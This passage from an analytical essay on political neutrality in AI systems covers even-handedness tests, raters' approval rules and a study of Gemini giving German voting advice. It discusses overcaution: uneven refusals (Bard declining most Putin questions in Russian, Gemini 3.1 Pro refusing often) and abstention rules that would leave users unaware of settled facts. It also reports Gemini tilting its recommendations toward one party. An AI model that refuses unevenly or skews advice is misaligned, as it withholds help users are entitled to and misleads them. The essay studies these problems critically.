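Anthropic's November 2025 test uses pairs of requests for the same thing from opposite political sides, such as a case for each US party's approach to healthcare. An AI grader checks whether the two answers are equally thorough and equally willing. The share of the 1,350 pairs answered even-handedly was 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. The gaps among the top four are too small to mean much, especially since the main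 grader was a Claude model. Newer models have since replaced all six.

A model can pass this test by writing two equally one-sided essays. That standard is sensible for essays that users request, but it doesn't show what the model would say to someone who asks whether assisted dying should be legal. Anthropic separately scored how often answers acknowledged opposing views, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so only 46% of the time. Comparing pairs of essays also works poorly for questions with more than two sides. In the visa example, a model could treat the skilled-worker and refugee groups identically and never mention relatives of citizens.

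Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe broader tests of how well models follow the whole Model Spec. In any such test, a person or model must interpret the rules. When OpenAI compared the public's rankings of answers with those of a model applying the Spec, it noted that a rule about fulfilling requests from any point on the opinion spectrum "could be interpreted in many different ways". It also thought the ranking model's earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced its interpretation. Pooled preferences can therefore affect an assistant through the model that judges its neutrality, even if the assistant never states an opinion.

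### Can an answer be neutral?

Declining to take a side solves part of the original problem. An assistant that describes the positions on visas doesn't present an even split as the answer, and if it does the same on every contested question, it has no set of views that could seem strange. People are used to civil servants and mediators doing this.

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible—But Here Is How to Approximate It* that no assistant can be completely neutral. People judge neutrality from different starting points, and developers' choices about data, training and design all favour some views over others. But they follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree, and suggest ways to get closer to it. For example, an assistant can refuse to answer, describe a range of reasonable views or disclose its lean, and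 users can have a choice of assistants with different leanings. Each approach has drawbacks. Refusing, for instance, stops the assistant from arguing for a side but also denies the user useful information.

In an abstract on Legal Theory Blog (*Tam on Language Models as Political Intermediaries*, 2026), Wendy Tam of Vanderbilt Law School argues that every answer a language model generates is framed, because a model composing an answer has to choose which considerations and authorities to include. A few models also answer millions of voters, so a small slant in what they include could matter more than the same slant in one newspaper.

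Refusing to answer can also convey an opinion, as Santurkar and colleagues argue. An assistant that readily discusses hospice care but won't discuss assisted dying suggests that assisted dying is an improper subject. The suggestion is stronger when refusals are uneven. Barmettler cites research in which Google's Bard refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but only 19% in English. Barmettler's own study excluded Gemini 3.1 Pro from the referendum results because the model refused so often.

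An assistant that abstains on only some questions can appear more politically lopsided than one that answers them all. Suppose an assistant would take the liberal side on ten questions and the conservative side on ten others, and its developer makes it abstain on the eight that attract the most complaints. If it would have taken the conservative side on seven of those eight, users will see nine liberal stances and three conservative ones.

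An assistant can't abstain on some tasks. If a charity asks it to rank grant applications, some for animal shelters and some for helping homeless people, it has to weigh animals against people. It could ask the charity for its priorities, but if it only described both sides, it wouldn't have ranked the applications.

Some answers are still less partisan than others. Explaining why people support and oppose assisted dying is clearly closer to neutral than arguing for legalization. Deciding which positions to include is harder. Under OpenAI's 2025 guidance, deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding counts as a lie of omission. That is a reason to mention the people who would allow assisted dying only in the last weeks of life, but developers can't use it to determine when the list of positions is long enough.

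### Asking people whether their view is there

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, had 1,209 Americans judge how well eight models' answers to 60 questions represented their own views. The researchers grouped participants with similar views and calculated the share of groups each answer represented. The models' averages ranged from 0.35 to 0.41, where 1 would mean that every group felt represented.

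A direct answer of ordinary length can't be expected to represent everybody, so a score of 1 may not be realistic. But the gap is large enough to suggest that an AI grader can rate an answer as balanced even when the answer leaves out what many people think.

Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposes a standard based on a similar question. He rejects the idea that a neutral assistant should have no effect on people's beliefs, because such an assistant would have to lie to stop users from changing their minds. Accuracy isn't enough either, since it is possible to deceive people using only true facts. Instead, he asks what share of each side would say that an answer fairly includes their perspective. If $a_k(y)$ is the share of side $k$ that approves of answer $y$, his rule, which he calls maximum equal approval, is

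$$\max_y\;a(y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad a_1(y)=a_2(y)=\dots=a(y)$$

An invented example with three drafts about assisted dying shows how the rule works.

| | Supporters who approve | Opponents who approve |
|---|---|---|
| Draft 1 | 85% | 50% |
| Draft 2 | 65% | 65% |
| Draft 3 | 90% | 75% |

If 60% of people support assisted dying, overall approval is 71% for draft 1 and 65% for draft 2. Stray's rule still picks draft 2, so the majority doesn't get an answer that suits it at the minority's expense. But if the rule requires strict equality, it also prefers draft 2 to draft 3, although both sides like draft 3 better. A developer could avoid this by looking at each draft's approval on the side that likes it less and choosing the draft where that approval is highest, which would be draft 3.

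Unlike the companies' tests, Stray's rule lets the people who hold the views in question decide whether an answer is fair. It is also much easier to satisfy than a requirement that they agree on a position. An opponent of assisted dying might reject any compromise on the law and still agree that an answer describes their objections fairly. But someone still has to decide which groups count as sides. If a developer surveys only supporters and opponents, people who want a narrow law have no say in whether the answer mentions them.

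### Disagreement as a trigger

A developer could use disagreement among raters to decide which questions are contested. Ordinary reward models are overconfident on divided cases, but models trained with distributional preference learning or similar methods can flag some of them. The assistant might then abstain whenever the predicted majority is smaller than, say, 80%.

Identifying disputed questions would require many more raters per question than most datasets have. MultiPref has four raters for each pair of answers. If the population splits 60–40 on a question, four randomly chosen raters will all agree about 16% of the time. If 90% of the population gets a factual question right, at least one of the four will get it wrong about 34% of the time. An assistant that declined to take a side whenever any rater dissented would decline on about a third of such factual questions and still take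 a side in some real moral disputes.

More raters would reduce these errors, but they wouldn't show why people disagree. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that much of the disagreement in ordinary preference data is about length and formatting. Agreement can also mislead, because raters who are nearly all secular may agree about assisted dying when the public doesn't.

A rule that the assistant abstain when raters disagree fails most seriously on settled facts that people dispute for political reasons. Raters might well disagree about whether human activity is the main cause of recent global warming. The evidence settles that question, so an assistant that abstained would mislead its users about what is known. The rule would also let anyone who could organize enough public doubt about a fact stop the assistant from stating it.

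Anthropic's constitution limits Claude's reticence mainly to questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Under it, Claude should say so plainly when the evidence is clear, even if some people won't like it. OpenAI's 2025 guidance ranks a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. OpenAI also states that the factual parts of an answer shouldn't change with how the user phrases the question. On global warming, both companies' guidance therefore favors a correct answer over abstaining. OpenAI's ranking doesn't help with whether assisted dying should be legal, because it assumes that there is a right answer.

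Stray's rule has trouble with disputed facts too. People on one side might approve of an accurate answer about global warming 95% of the time, and people on the other side 20% of the time. The answer could describe the doubters' arguments and explain why they fail, but many doubters presumably wouldn't call that fair. To make approval equal, the assistant might have to present the evidence as weaker than it is.

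Many contested questions have a factual part and a moral part, and an assistant can treat them differently. Researchers can study how often patients in places with legal assisted dying report feeling pressured, so an assistant should report what they have found. It could abstain on whether a given level of that risk is acceptable. If a rater opposes a law only because they have misread it, their vote is not evidence that the law's wording is a matter of opinion.

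Disagreement among raters is therefore more useful for finding questions that people need to examine than for deciding automatically when the assistant should abstain. Even after raters correct any factual mistakes, they may disagree about what kind of question they are facing. Some think biology settles when a human life with full moral status begins, while others think no biological fact could. A developer who classifies the question as contested has rejected the first group's view.

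### A test with 6,022 voters

An assistant that helps users apply their own values might avoid these problems, because the user supplies the values. Voting advice is a good test. Websites such as Smartvote and Germany's Wahl-O-Mat already match people with parties, and users can ask a chatbot to do the same. Before the 2024 US election, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would not recommend candidates even when asked. But Atkinson and Saproza (2026) found in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* that the models they tried usually recommended someone when pressed.

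They used a survey of 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 federal election. Each person had given a position from 1 to 11 on taxes and social spending, immigration, and climate policy, and had rated how important each issue was from 1 to 5. The researchers gave these answers to Gemini 3 Flash, without any information about age, class or education, and had it recommend one party per person. They scored the match between a voter and party $j$ as

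$$C_j=-\sum_i w_i\,|x_i-z_{ij}|$$

where $x_i$ is the voter's position on issue $i$, $w_i$ is its importance to the voter and $z_{ij}$ is the party's position according to a survey of experts. A perfect match scores 0. Here is an invented voter with two invented parties:

| | Taxes and spending | Immigration | Climate | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter's position | 6 | 9 | 4 | |
| Importance | 2 | 5 | 3 | |
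| Party F | 6 | 8 | 9 | −20 |
| Party G | 7 | 6 | 4 | −17 |

An adviser using the formula would recommend party G, although party F is closer on immigration, the issue that matters most to this voter. Someone who would never vote for a party they disagreed with on immigration might reasonably choose F. Even when all the values come from one person, the adviser needs a rule for combining them, and the choice of rule can change the advice.

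Gemini's recommendation was a better match than the party they had actually voted for in the case of just over half of the voters. It was the same party for just over a third and a worse match for just over 12%. The average gain was 7.84, equivalent to moving about 1.5 points closer to one's party on an issue of the greatest importance. The predicted gain was 43% higher for people with the least interest in politics than for those with the most, and 32% higher for people with the least formal education than for those with the most.

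That last result is encouraging, because the people who use existing voting advice websites tend to be young, well educated and interested in politics. The overall gain is less surprising, because people also vote based on candidates, other policies and past performance in government. Advice based on only three issues should therefore often beat their actual votes when the score counts only those issues. Atkinson and Saproza stress that a better score doesn't mean a voter would have been better off. Likewise, the 12% figure isn't an estimate of how many people would have been harmed.

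It does reveal avoidable errors, though. Applying the researchers' formula to every voter would have given nobody a worse match than their actual vote. Gemini chose a different party from the formula for 32% of voters, and its departures favoured some parties. It recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of the sample, whereas the formula recommended the party to about 19% and just under 15% had voted for it. Gemini recommended the far-left Die Linke to under 2%, compared with 5% for the formula. Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to people whom the formula had matched with the centre-right CDU/CSU or the liberal FDP.

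Most studies of models' own answers find a left lean, so a developer couldn't have predicted this pattern from an ordinary test of political bias. An assistant that never expresses an opinion can evidently still tilt advice based on other people's opinions. Atkinson and Saproza don't know the cause, but they suggest that the AfD may appear more often in the training text than smaller parties do, or that Gemini may place the parties differently from the experts.

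Nobody in the study received advice, and real users wouldn't describe their views as a row of numbers. Real users might also get different recommendations depending on their earlier conversations. The model handled voters in batches of 20, which may also have affected its accuracy.

A developer could remove some of these errors by having the assistant ask about the user's views and enter the answers into a published formula, so the user could check the calculation. Showing how each party compares on every issue might be better still. Dana may find that no party supports both a maximum income and almost no immigration. A single recommendation would hide that choice from her, but with a comparison she could decide which of the two she is willing to give up.
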